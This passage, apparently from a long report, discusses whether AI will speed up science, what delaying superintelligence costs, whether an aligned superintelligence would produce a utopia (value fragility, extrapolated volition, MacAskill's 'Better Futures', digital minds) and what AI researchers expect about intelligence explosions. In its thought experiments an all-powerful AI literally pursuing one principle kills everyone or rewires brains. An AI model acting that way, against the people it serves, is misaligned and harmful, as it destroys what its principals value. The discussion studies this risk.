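Amodei wants a tenfold speed-up in biology and expects AI to do or direct nearly everything biologists do. Benjamin Jones's limit therefore rules out that speed-up only if more than half of the human work in biology will resist automation. But the limit is very sensitive to that share, which nobody has measured well. The strength of the bottlenecks is also uncertain. Jones based his central value on a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study examined how the members of human teams depend on one another, and machines may depend on one another differently. He also argues, more simply, that a computer now does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy millions of times better.

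In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) makes the same observation about whole economies. A desktop computer user has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive. To estimate what this means for growth, Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied how automation has contributed to the American economy since 1950 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They find that if AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth will reach only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If AI instead makes every industry improve like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These results are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti had to ask ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call heroic.

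Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists and AI companies mainly to weak links. Even people who take powerful AI seriously can disagree widely about growth. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, the economy is growing by 13 per cent a year in 2040, which would double it in less than six years. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti assume, and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent, which would double the economy in less than three years. Historical data can't settle this disagreement, since no past technology could do most human tasks.

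### Discoveries in 2026

If weak links matter, AI should speed up mathematics before medicine, because mathematicians don't need laboratories. Results from 2026 fit that expectation. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. They include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

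A proof that passes the check is almost certainly valid. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and decide whether the result matters. If mathematicians accept even a modest share of the papers as important, AI will have greatly sped up at least one science. That would support MacAskill and Moorhouse's view of fields that advance by thought alone, but it wouldn't show that the same speed is possible in fields where researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

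The best-known biological result is less clear. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. But a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as *The New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Claude may have made a real contribution, and AI that helps experts finish their work would be valuable. But we can't estimate how much time Claude saved without knowing how long the group would have taken on its own, and one disputed case isn't enough evidence that AI would increase the rate of discovery tenfold.

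### What a year's delay costs people now alive

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Suppose a superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, unless it killed everyone. If people delayed it by a year to make it safer, 60 million would die in the meantime, so the delay would be worth it only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A reduction of one point would save 80 million lives on average, and a reduction of half a point would save 40 million.

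That figure is slightly too high, because some of those who die during the delay would have died anyway in a failed launch. If the launch has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, only four in five of the people who die during the delay would have lived without it, and the break-even point falls to 0.6 points.

The assumption that superintelligence would prevent every death is also very optimistic. If it prevented half of them, a year's delay would break even by reducing the risk of extinction by only about 0.38 percentage points. If it cured diseases without slowing ageing, it would mostly save old people, who might each gain ten years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Counting years of life instead of deaths, the break-even point would be about 0.19 percentage points. Slow clinical trials wouldn't by themselves make delay less harmful. If cures arrived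 six years after superintelligence, postponing superintelligence by a year would still postpone the cures by a year.

The calculation also applies to short delays. If Anthropic's pause in pretraining delayed superintelligence everywhere by six weeks, the pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. Because Anthropic's rivals are still training, the actual delay is probably much shorter, so a smaller reduction would be enough, but the pause may also do less for safety.

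### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the most detailed argument that a long delay would be bad for people now alive. He compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids the risk of dying during it but keeps the disease. Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in that position, because 170,000 people die every day.

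His simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 years more on average. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if the chance of survival times 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below about 97 per cent. This limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

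Few people propose never building superintelligence, so his model of when to launch is more useful. Waiting allows safety research to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. The best moment comes when another year of research would save no more life than another year of waiting would cost. These are some of his results, with the risk that remains at launch worked out from them:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20 per cent | Best delay if it starts at 50 per cent | Risk at launch |
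|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of its current level | None | None | 20 or 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 8 months | 9.4 years | About 19 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | About 3 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | About 1 per cent |

In this model, slow safety research favours an early launch because waiting does little to reduce the risk. It is strange to advise people to accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction precisely because they don't know how to reduce it.

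The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that one in 40, or 2.5 per cent, dies each year. That would be 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number he cites. The average is right, but too many of the deaths come early. Most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. The real death rate is about 0.75 per cent and will rise as they grow older. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, his formula with a 1 per cent death rate gives a best delay of about eight and a half years instead of eight months, and a risk at launch of about 8 per cent instead of 19.

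People who care less about distant years have less reason to take risks for a chance of living for centuries. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. But even at that rate, the best choice is again to launch at once if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now.

In Bostrom's more realistic model, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before using it widely. This plan depends on developers being able to study a superintelligence safely before they release it, which the Hugging Face incident puts in doubt.

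Bostrom acknowledges that the best launch date differs between people. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose and less time to wait than a healthy 20-year-old. He thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a patient decides for herself, while a developer would be deciding for 8 billion people without consulting most of them.

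The mathematician Olle Häggström, writing in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, another critic expected people to quote it in support of acceleration even though it sets aside nearly every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a complicated question and doesn't endorse the result as his overall view. That is a fair defence, but it also means that nobody should use the result to decide when to launch superintelligence.

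### Growth against the risk of extinction

Bostrom measures the benefits in years of life, but many of the hoped-for benefits are economic. Charles Jones weighed these against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his basic example, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones asks when people should stop using it and keep what they have gained.

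In Jones's model, another year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption but carries a 1 per cent risk of losing everything. The extra year is worth having as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption. Jones starts from a value of about six times. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money, and it eventually reaches ten.

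How long people should keep using AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as they get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, they should continue for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. Economists can't measure this rate precisely, yet a small change in it changes the acceptable risk roughly eightfold.

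Extra consumption adds little to a rich person's life, but a tenth healthy decade may be worth as much as the first. Jones found that people should accept far more risk from AI if it also greatly reduces mortality. The case for hurrying therefore depends mainly on medicine, where slow trials make early benefits hardest to achieve.

Weak links might also cause the harm to arrive before the benefits. Charles Jones points out that the largest gains require automating nearly every link in a chain, while breaking one link can do great damage. Someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at programming to attack the financial system, years before any AI could run a drug trial.

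### Counting future generations

All these calculations consider only people who are already alive, but extinction would also prevent all later human lives. Bostrom considered those lives in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which at first looks like an argument for hurrying. He estimated that the stars in our part of the universe could support so many people that each second's delay in settling them loses about 100 trillion potential human lives.

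But Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny part of what is available, while extinction loses all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would make up for a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom's two papers don't contradict each other, because in 2026 he left future generations aside and said that he might treat them in later work.

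The break-even point changes enormously with the number of people who count:

| Who or what counts | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| People now alive, if superintelligence would prevent every death | 0.75 percentage points |
| The same people, plus 800 billion who might live later | About 0.007 points |
| A future that lasts a billion years, measured by the time lost | 0.0000001 points |

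The second row does not require settling other star systems, since at the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 800 billion more people would be born in roughly 6,000 years.

Some philosophers reject this reasoning because never existing doesn't harm anyone. On their view, only the first row counts, although many parents and grandparents would still care what happens after they die. Others give each future person some weight, but less than a person now alive. Even a small weight makes a large difference. If each of the 800 billion counts for one-hundredth as much as a person now alive, the break-even point is about 0.38 points, half the original figure.

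The tiny numbers in the last two rows do not justify unlimited delay, because people face other threats while they wait. Suppose nuclear war and engineered diseases together have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove that danger. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would then have to cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points, regardless of how many future people are counted. Safety research would also have to make real progress during that year. If developers spent it stockpiling chips and improving algorithms for a sudden restart, the risk could be higher after the delay than before it.

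## Arguments over whether the result would be a utopia

If developers aligned a superintelligence, no small group seized control of it, and it ended poverty and most disease, almost everyone would be far better off than today. The result might still fall well short of a utopia. People might settle for much less than was possible, or they might give the system a mistaken idea of what is good, and it could reshape the world to fit that idea as easily as a correct one.

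### Why a simple goal would go wrong

In his essay *Value Is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that human value has many parts, and that a future missing just one of them could be almost worthless. In his main example, a superintelligence that shared every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition, might find the single best experience and replay it for ever. He compared this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine out of ten digits right doesn't connect the caller to someone 90 per cent like the person they wanted.

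Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, supported the claim with a thought experiment. An all-powerful genie asks for a set of moral principles, which it will enforce exactly, throughout the universe and for ever. If the principle is to maximise pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one blissful moment. If it is to minimise human suffering, the genie might painlessly kill everyone. If it is to satisfy human desires as fully as possible, the genie might alter people's brains so that they want only to lie on the ground, because that would be easier than satisfying their present desires, which conflict.

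All three principles give sensible advice in ordinary life, where reducing suffering usually means treating pain or feeding someone. They go wrong when an agent with enormous power pursues one of them with nothing to balance it. Muehlhauser and Helm don't claim to have refuted every moral theory, and they list more than a dozen they did not examine.

People can't easily write down a full list of their values instead, because they don't know their own minds well enough. In one experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, men looked at two photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

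Unlike the genie, today's language models mostly don't take instructions literally. A chatbot asked how to make people happy will suggest friends and sleep rather than brain surgery. But the genie's power is still a problem. A person who never gets bored can't impose her tastes on everyone else, whereas a superintelligence that ran the world on nearly correct values could repeat the same mistake everywhere. The mistake would do less damage if the system left people to run most of their own lives, so developers have a reason to limit what it decides as well as to improve its values.

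### What people would want if they knew more

Muehlhauser and Helm recommend that the system work out which values people would hold under better conditions, and act on those. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. He described it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished to be, and had grown up further together. The system would predict what each person would wish under these conditions and act where those wishes agree.

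Suppose a superintelligence has learned to abolish grief, and three people must decide what it should do. Ana wants it to remove grief from everyone, because her father never recovered from losing his wife. Ben and Carl want to forbid the treatment, Ben because he believes mourning helps the dead, and Carl because he thinks people who can't grieve can't really love.

The system would predict how these wishes would change. If the treatment leaves people's love for one another intact, Carl would drop his objection once he knew this. If most people who have recovered from a loss are glad that they grieved, Ana would want people to have a choice once she knew that. Ben's wish depends on a religious belief. If the belief is false, learning this would remove his main reason, though he might still think that mourning shows loyalty.

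After more reflection together, all three might agree that adults should decide for themselves but still disagree about whether parents may give the treatment to children. The system would then offer the treatment to adults and leave the question of children to ordinary politics. Yudkowsky wanted the system to need less agreement to hold back than to act.

### Whether wishes would converge

The example ends in partial agreement because its facts favour a compromise. In a harder case, more reflection might make people disagree more. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be far apart.

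People with very different outlooks agree today on the value of health, wealth and freedom. But these things help with almost any goal, so the agreement is weak evidence of what people want for its own sake. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about getting what they want will both pay for a hospital. With a superintelligence's help, the first might design a life of unbroken bliss with hardly any desires, and the second a life full of satisfied ambitions with little pleasure.

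Past moral progress is also weaker evidence of convergence than it seems. Attitudes to slavery and women's rights have improved in much of the world, which could mean that people gradually discover moral truths. But Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread because the countries that industrialised early happened to hold them, because those values suited industrial economies, or because trade rewards people who conform. None of these causes would necessarily continue once AI did most of the work. And people who suffered discrimination often won their rights by protesting, which farm animals and people who don't yet exist can't do.

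Superintelligent advisers would help resolve moral disagreements by correcting factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which probably cause many of them. How much disagreement would remain depends on the old philosophical question of whether there are moral facts, or arguments strong enough to persuade any careful thinker. If so, people who start with different moral views may come to agree. If not, better reasoning will only help each of them apply their own views more consistently.

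Full agreement may not be necessary, however. Forethought thinks the most likely route to an excellent future is for some people to find the right values and then trade with everyone else. For example, if one group cared mainly about wild nature on Earth and another about settling distant galaxies, each could have nearly everything it wanted. Trade works much less well when two groups want incompatible things in the same place, or when one group tries to get its way by threatening to create something the other hates.

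### Whose wishes count

Before a system can extrapolate people's wishes, somebody must decide whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky proposed including every living human, partly so that nobody would have a reason to fight over the choice. That is fairer than including only the programmers, but it leaves out animals and future generations unless living people would want the system to consider them. Extrapolation can't settle who should be included, because finding out who people think should count requires first choosing which people to ask.

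Someone must also choose the method of extrapolation, and that choice could affect the result. Ben might come to one view if he talked to Ana first and another if he talked to a priest first. Muehlhauser and Helm consider the condition that people had "grown up farther together" especially open to challenge, because people might have done so in countless ways.

Even a perfect prediction might not give the system a right to act. Ben never agreed to the treatment. His only evidence that a wiser version of himself would have agreed is the system's prediction, which he can't check without becoming that person. Rulers have often claimed to know what their subjects really want. The system could reduce this danger by advising Ben and waiting for him to change his mind, but then it would be acting on what he actually wants rather than what he would want if he were wiser.

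### How narrow the target is

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argued that a near-best future is a narrow target that people are unlikely to hit by accident. The series describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily on Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Most people would call this a utopia, but MacAskill thinks it could still lose most of the value that the future might have had.

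He measures a future's value by comparing it with a gamble between the best future and extinction. For example, a future has a third of the best one's value if it is as good as a one-in-three chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. "Best" means the best that people could realistically reach if things went exceptionally well. A future counts as near-best if it has at least 90 per cent of that value, and as mostly great if it has more than half.

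A flaw could be serious without being obvious. Slavery and the subjugation of women seemed normal in most farming societies, sometimes even to the victims. People today raise tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions, and few of them think about it much. MacAskill lists many questions that a rich and peaceful society could get just as badly wrong, including what makes a life good, how many people there should be, how to treat digital minds, who should own the resources of space, and how long to reflect before making permanent choices.

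He suggests that such factors may multiply, so a low score on one drags down the whole. Suppose there are five independent factors and a society scores 0.8 out of 1 on each. The future then has 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of the possible value, or 33 per cent. Other scores give these results:

| Scores on the five factors | Average score | Share of the possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on all five | 0.80 | 33 per cent |
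| Perfect on four, 0.1 on the fifth | 0.82 | 10 per cent |
| 0.87 on all five | 0.87 | About 50 per cent |
| 0.98 on all five | 0.98 | About 90 per cent |

A society could therefore do well on average and still miss most of the value. MacAskill compares this to a person with good health, money and friends who suffers from severe depression. Her life may be much closer to an ordinary one than to the best lives, even though only one thing is wrong.

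If MacAskill is right, improving a good future could matter as much as preventing extinction. Forethought reports that he now expects a future in which humanity survives to have between 5 and 10 per cent of the best possible value. If the figure is 10 per cent and humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, raising the figure to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk of extinction. But this comparison leaves out any special duty to people now alive, who would lose everything if humanity died out and might gain little from better arrangements in distant galaxies. MacAskill accepts that such duties generally favour work on survival.

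### Whether the factors really multiply

The five factors are probably not independent, which matters a great deal if their scores are uncertain. If every score is certain to be 0.8, the product is 33 per cent whether or not the factors share a cause. But suppose each factor has an 80 per cent chance of scoring 1 and a 20 per cent chance of scoring 0. The future will then have, on average, 33 per cent of the possible value if the five chances are independent, but 80 per cent if one common cause decides all five together.

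There could well be such a cause. A society that thinks carefully about the rights of digital minds will probably also think carefully about who owns the stars, and a dictatorship may get both wrong. In MacAskill's harsher example, each of the five scores is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the average future has only about 3 per cent of the possible value. If all five scores always matched, the average would be about 17 per cent, which is more than five times as high but still low.

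It is also unclear whether the factors should be multiplied. Severe depression can spoil the rest of a life, but a person with no ear for music may live just as well as others by enjoying other things. If greater happiness could make up for a lack of variety, a future's value would be closer to the average of its scores than to their product. MacAskill offers multiplication only as a toy model, and its results depend on assuming that one virtue can't replace another.

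An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, objects that scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing. A civilisation that spread suffering animals across the galaxy, or mistreated trillions of conscious machines, might be worse than an empty one. Allowing negative scores would not fix the model, because it multiplies scores and two negatives make a positive, so a society could appear to cancel one atrocity by committing another. The model is useful for comparing good futures, but people need a different one to decide how much to fear terrible ones.

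### Whether value has a ceiling

Most people would surely choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best possible future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. They may think that value has an upper limit, and that a hundred billion happy and free people would already be close to it. If they are right, many different futures would count as very good.

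MacAskill finds this view hard to sustain. If value has no limit, and two equally good galaxies are twice as good as one, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what people could achieve across all the galaxies within reach. A limit on the value of the whole universe would hardly change this, because the universe probably contains many other civilisations. Humanity's contribution would then be a tiny part of the total, and doubling it would still be about twice as good. For the view to hold, the limit would have to apply to the difference that humanity makes.

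Even then, the result depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose one solar system of happy people gets halfway to the limit on value, and an equal amount of misery takes away as much value as the happiness adds. If a civilisation spread across ten billion trillion stars and were happy everywhere except for one solar system's worth of misery, the future would lose half of its possible value.

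People could avoid that result by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit. A little misery would then hardly matter in a huge happy civilisation. But suppose misery across a million galaxies exactly cancelled happiness across many more. Adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one, which is also hard to believe.

These are real difficulties, but the view without a limit has an equally bad one. It implies that a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Since every option has some implausible consequence, it is reasonable to trust the judgement that the common-sense utopia would be good enough and to doubt the theories instead.

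MacAskill also argues that the best things may be far better than good ones. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence, because people are bad at measuring their experiences from memory. Still, minds very different from human ones might have experiences that no person can imagine, and a society that never looked for them could miss them without knowing it.

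A future could fall far short of the best possible one and still be wonderful. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Moorhouse said that a future with only one part in 100,000 of the greatest possible value may sound barren, but all the joy and discovery in it would be real. It would be too far from the best to count as a utopia, but most people alive today would probably be delighted with it.

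### The place of digital minds

Digital minds could affect how good the future is more than any other factor, because there might be trillions of them. Nobody knows whether they would be conscious. In the interview *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"* (2025), MacAskill said he had "no clue" what a good society of people and digital minds would look like.

At present, people own AI systems and may do what they like with them. If future systems could suffer or flourish, keeping this arrangement would create a society of masters and servants, however happy the masters were. Developers might build the servants to enjoy their work and never complain. Some philosophers think that would solve the problem. Others think it is wrong to own a being that matters morally, even if it is content, just as it would be wrong to raise a child to want only to serve.

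Full equality between humans and digital minds would also create problems. If a trillion digital minds each had a vote, the world's 8 billion people would hold less than 1 per cent of the total. Even if each digital vote counted for only one-hundredth of a human one, the digital minds would have a majority. They might use it kindly, but people would no longer control their own future.

One compromise would be to protect digital minds from harm without giving them the vote, as most countries do with children. This is easier to defend for children because they can vote once they grow up, while a digital mind might understand politics better than any voter and still never be allowed to vote.

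People might also make the opposite mistake and give up land, energy and political power for machines that feel nothing. In the extreme case, machines could replace people completely, leaving a busy, inventive civilisation in which nobody feels anything. Research on consciousness may eventually help people tell whether a machine has feelings, but the machine's own statements are weak evidence, because a system that learned from human writing will talk about feelings whether or not it has any.

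MacAskill suggests a legal framework that expires after 20 years, so that people must write a new one using what they have learned by then. The expiry date would make it harder for the companies that own the AI systems to treat the first rules as permanent. But it might not be enough, because those companies would have 20 years to become rich and would lobby for the same rules again.

### Purpose when nobody needs to make an effort

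Human lives could also go wrong in a world of plenty. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumes that technology is fully developed and society well run, then asks what people would have left to do. People without jobs could still exercise to stay fit, study to understand things, and choose furniture for their homes. But these efforts would also become pointless if a pill kept them fit, a machine put knowledge directly into their brains, and an AI chose furniture they liked better than anything they would have picked.

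Boredom would be easy to cure, because the same technology could adjust people's brains to keep them always interested. Bostrom doesn't think this settles the matter, since a person can be fascinated by something pointless. He thinks pleasure, rich experience, and activities people enjoy for their own sake would remain valuable. He also includes purposes people invent, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into a hole with a club, and purposes that come from ties to other people. For example, if a woman has promised her grandmother to look after the family grave herself, a robot can't keep the promise for her.

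One objection is that an invented purpose may feel hollow because the person who invented it can drop it at any time. Mountaineers could take a helicopter, but they don't seem to think this makes the climb pointless. The objection is stronger against a world where every purpose is invented. A mountaineer goes home to a family that depends on her, while someone in Bostrom's world might never be needed except as company. Bostrom grants that urgent and weighty purposes would become rarer, but a person who now spends hours a day carrying water would still be much better off.

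Yudkowsky had worked on the same question in his *Fun Theory* essays of 2008 and 2009. He thought that most descriptions of utopia fail because nobody would want to live in them. He concluded that for a very long life to stay worth living, people need difficult challenges, new kinds of things to learn, and an effect on their own lives and those of their friends. A good future would remove drudgery and keep the interesting difficulties. As people became more intelligent, they would be able to enjoy harder problems, so they need not run out.

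Yudkowsky also worried that superintelligent machines could turn people into minor characters in their own history. He therefore suggested that a Friendly AI might improve the background conditions of life and leave people to solve their own problems within them. It is hard to decide which problems to leave. It would be monstrous for an AI that could cure a dying child to hold back so that her doctors could have a challenge. But if the AI cures everything serious, little is at stake in the challenges that remain. The proposal works best for problems that are hard and absorbing but do no great harm if left unsolved, such as those in mathematics or art.

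The philosopher John Danaher accepts that people's activities would have low stakes and argues that people could still flourish. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he claims that paid work is bad for most people and that they should welcome its disappearance. He proposes that they turn to games and virtual worlds, terms he uses broadly to include sports, crafts and any other activity whose results don't matter much outside it. He draws on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Players can still acquire real skills, show real courage and make real friends, even if the game is not important.

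Chess offers some support. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and today a phone can beat anyone, yet millions of people still play and follow the best human players. They evidently don't mind that a machine plays better. But nearly all of them have other things in their lives, so the popularity of chess doesn't show that people would be satisfied with games alone.

Critics compare Danaher's virtual worlds to the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine would give its users any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. The comparison is partly unfair, since players in a shared virtual world make real choices and meet real people. Suits raised a deeper worry at the end of his book, where he imagined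 that people in a world of games might decide their lives weren't worth living once they learned that games were all they had.

These arguments assume that everyone would need the same sort of purpose. Some people are happy to spend a month on a beach, while others become miserable within a week. A solved world might suit the first group but leave the second missing the old world, unless they could change their temperament or live somewhere that still had difficulties.

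### Blueprints and frameworks

Differences like these are one reason to distrust any single plan for a perfect society. The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic case against such plans in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), with the dictatorships of his time in mind. He argued that rebuilding a whole society to a blueprint requires giving a few planners great power, and that these planners will have to silence the many people whom the changes hurt. They will then hear little about their mistakes. They also can't tell which change caused which result, because they change everything at once. Popper recommended "piecemeal" reform, in which people tackle the worst evils one at a time and learn from each attempt.

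Superintelligence would weaken part of this argument. A planner with an excellent model of society might predict a reform's effects well enough to avoid many of the errors Popper feared. But he also argued that reason can't settle which ideal is right, so people who disagree about it may end up using force. Better predictions don't solve that problem. They could make it worse, because past utopian projects often collapsed through incompetence, and a superintelligence could keep a bad one running indefinitely.

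Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), another essay by MacAskill, agrees with Popper that people shouldn't trust their own utopias, since every generation has described perfect societies that its descendants found appalling. But it argues that piecemeal reform gives too little guidance during an intelligence explosion, when many huge problems would arrive together. People would have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to improve their institutions. They couldn't settle this by asking which problem is most urgent, because each would look urgent to somebody.

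In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the book that contains the experience machine, Nozick argued that people are too different for one kind of community to be best for all of them. He proposed a framework for many utopias, in which anyone may start a community with its own rules and anyone may leave. A strict religious village could exist beside a commune of artists, as long as neither forced people to join or stay. People who wanted hardship could set up a community where machines would not help them.

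Abundance would make this proposal more practical, because people often stay in places they dislike only because they can't afford to leave. But the right to leave protects only those who can use it. Children don't choose the community they grow up in, and by the time they can leave, they may know nothing else. Digital minds would be in a worse position, because a community could create minds that never want to leave, or keep them on computers it owns. To prevent this, some authority would have to inspect every community and overrule its customs, and people would disagree about when it should intervene.

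Communities would also grow at different rates. If one copied digital citizens as fast as it could and sent probes to claim distant stars, it might soon own nearly everything, while the religious village still had only its valley. The villagers might not mind, but the values of the fastest-growing community, good or bad, would then shape almost all of the future.

### Aiming for a place from which good futures remain reachable

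In his essay *Viatopia*, MacAskill uses the word for a halfway stage at which a society is well placed to reach a near-best future but doesn't yet know what that future would look like. Forethought compares this to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do but can see that a good education will help.

The essay suggests that nearly any society would benefit from wealth, scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. A viatopia would also keep many possible futures open, encourage people to think about their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win. One way to do this is a "long reflection", in which people first make themselves safe and then take their time to work out what a flourishing society would be. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill gave the main reason for waiting, which is that locking in today's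 best guesses could make undetected errors permanent.

A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* argued that people should stop thinking of utopia as an island to sail to and improve the ship instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think people will probably miss the island, so it would be better to make society reliably good at moving towards better places, even if it never reaches the best one. This is a fair criticism of anyone who would sacrifice a good future for a small chance of a perfect one. It applies less to viatopia, which mostly consists of making society better in this way.

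The list of benefits is less neutral than it looks. A community that believes technology corrupts people wouldn't count more technology as a benefit, and a religious believer who already knows how people should live may see no point in a long public debate about it. Waiting would also be bad for people who die in the meantime, unless the reflection happens after superintelligence has made life safe and long. Nobody has explained how people would know when they had reflected enough to make a permanent choice.

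Keeping the future open would require considerable control. Some choices are hard to reverse, so one impatient group could close off options for everyone by claiming most of the resources of space or creating vast numbers of minds that shared its views. Somebody would have to be able to stop such a group anywhere it might act, and whoever could do that could also impose a utopia of their own.

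## What researchers, forecasters and the public expect

Nobody has yet observed an intelligence explosion, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. People who build or study AI have better grounds for their judgements than most. Their opinions can show where informed people agree and disagree, but agreement doesn't prove a claim true, because researchers who read the same papers and use the same tools may all be wrong for the same reason.

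### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 people invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewers found seven participants through papers on self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and earlier participants' recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were at universities, five of them as doctoral students. The interviewers asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which probably widened the range of views, but someone who thought the subject silly would probably have turned down the invitation.

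Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar route, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. Only two clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, and 11 mentioned a shortage of computing power as a possible limit. A person can therefore accept that recursive self-improvement is possible without expecting an explosion. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion strictly, as a process that eventually sustains itself without people.

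Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers said they had seen confident predictions of failure repeatedly turn out wrong, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

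It is hard to know which group to trust more. The company researchers see newer systems, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies benefit when investors believe in it too. The interviews don't show how much the researchers' views come from better information and how much from these other influences.

Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release such models. The paper's abstract gives 17 of 25 for a looser version of the first claim. Field and colleagues had Claude sort the transcripts into these categories, so the exact counts are less reliable than the reasons people gave. If companies keep their best models private, academics will know less and less about the systems they are asked to forecast.

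### What AI Impacts asked about an explosion

AI Impacts, a research group, ran much larger surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covered 2,778 people in October 2023. Each participant answered one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. One question presented the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. A slim majority of those who answered it thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

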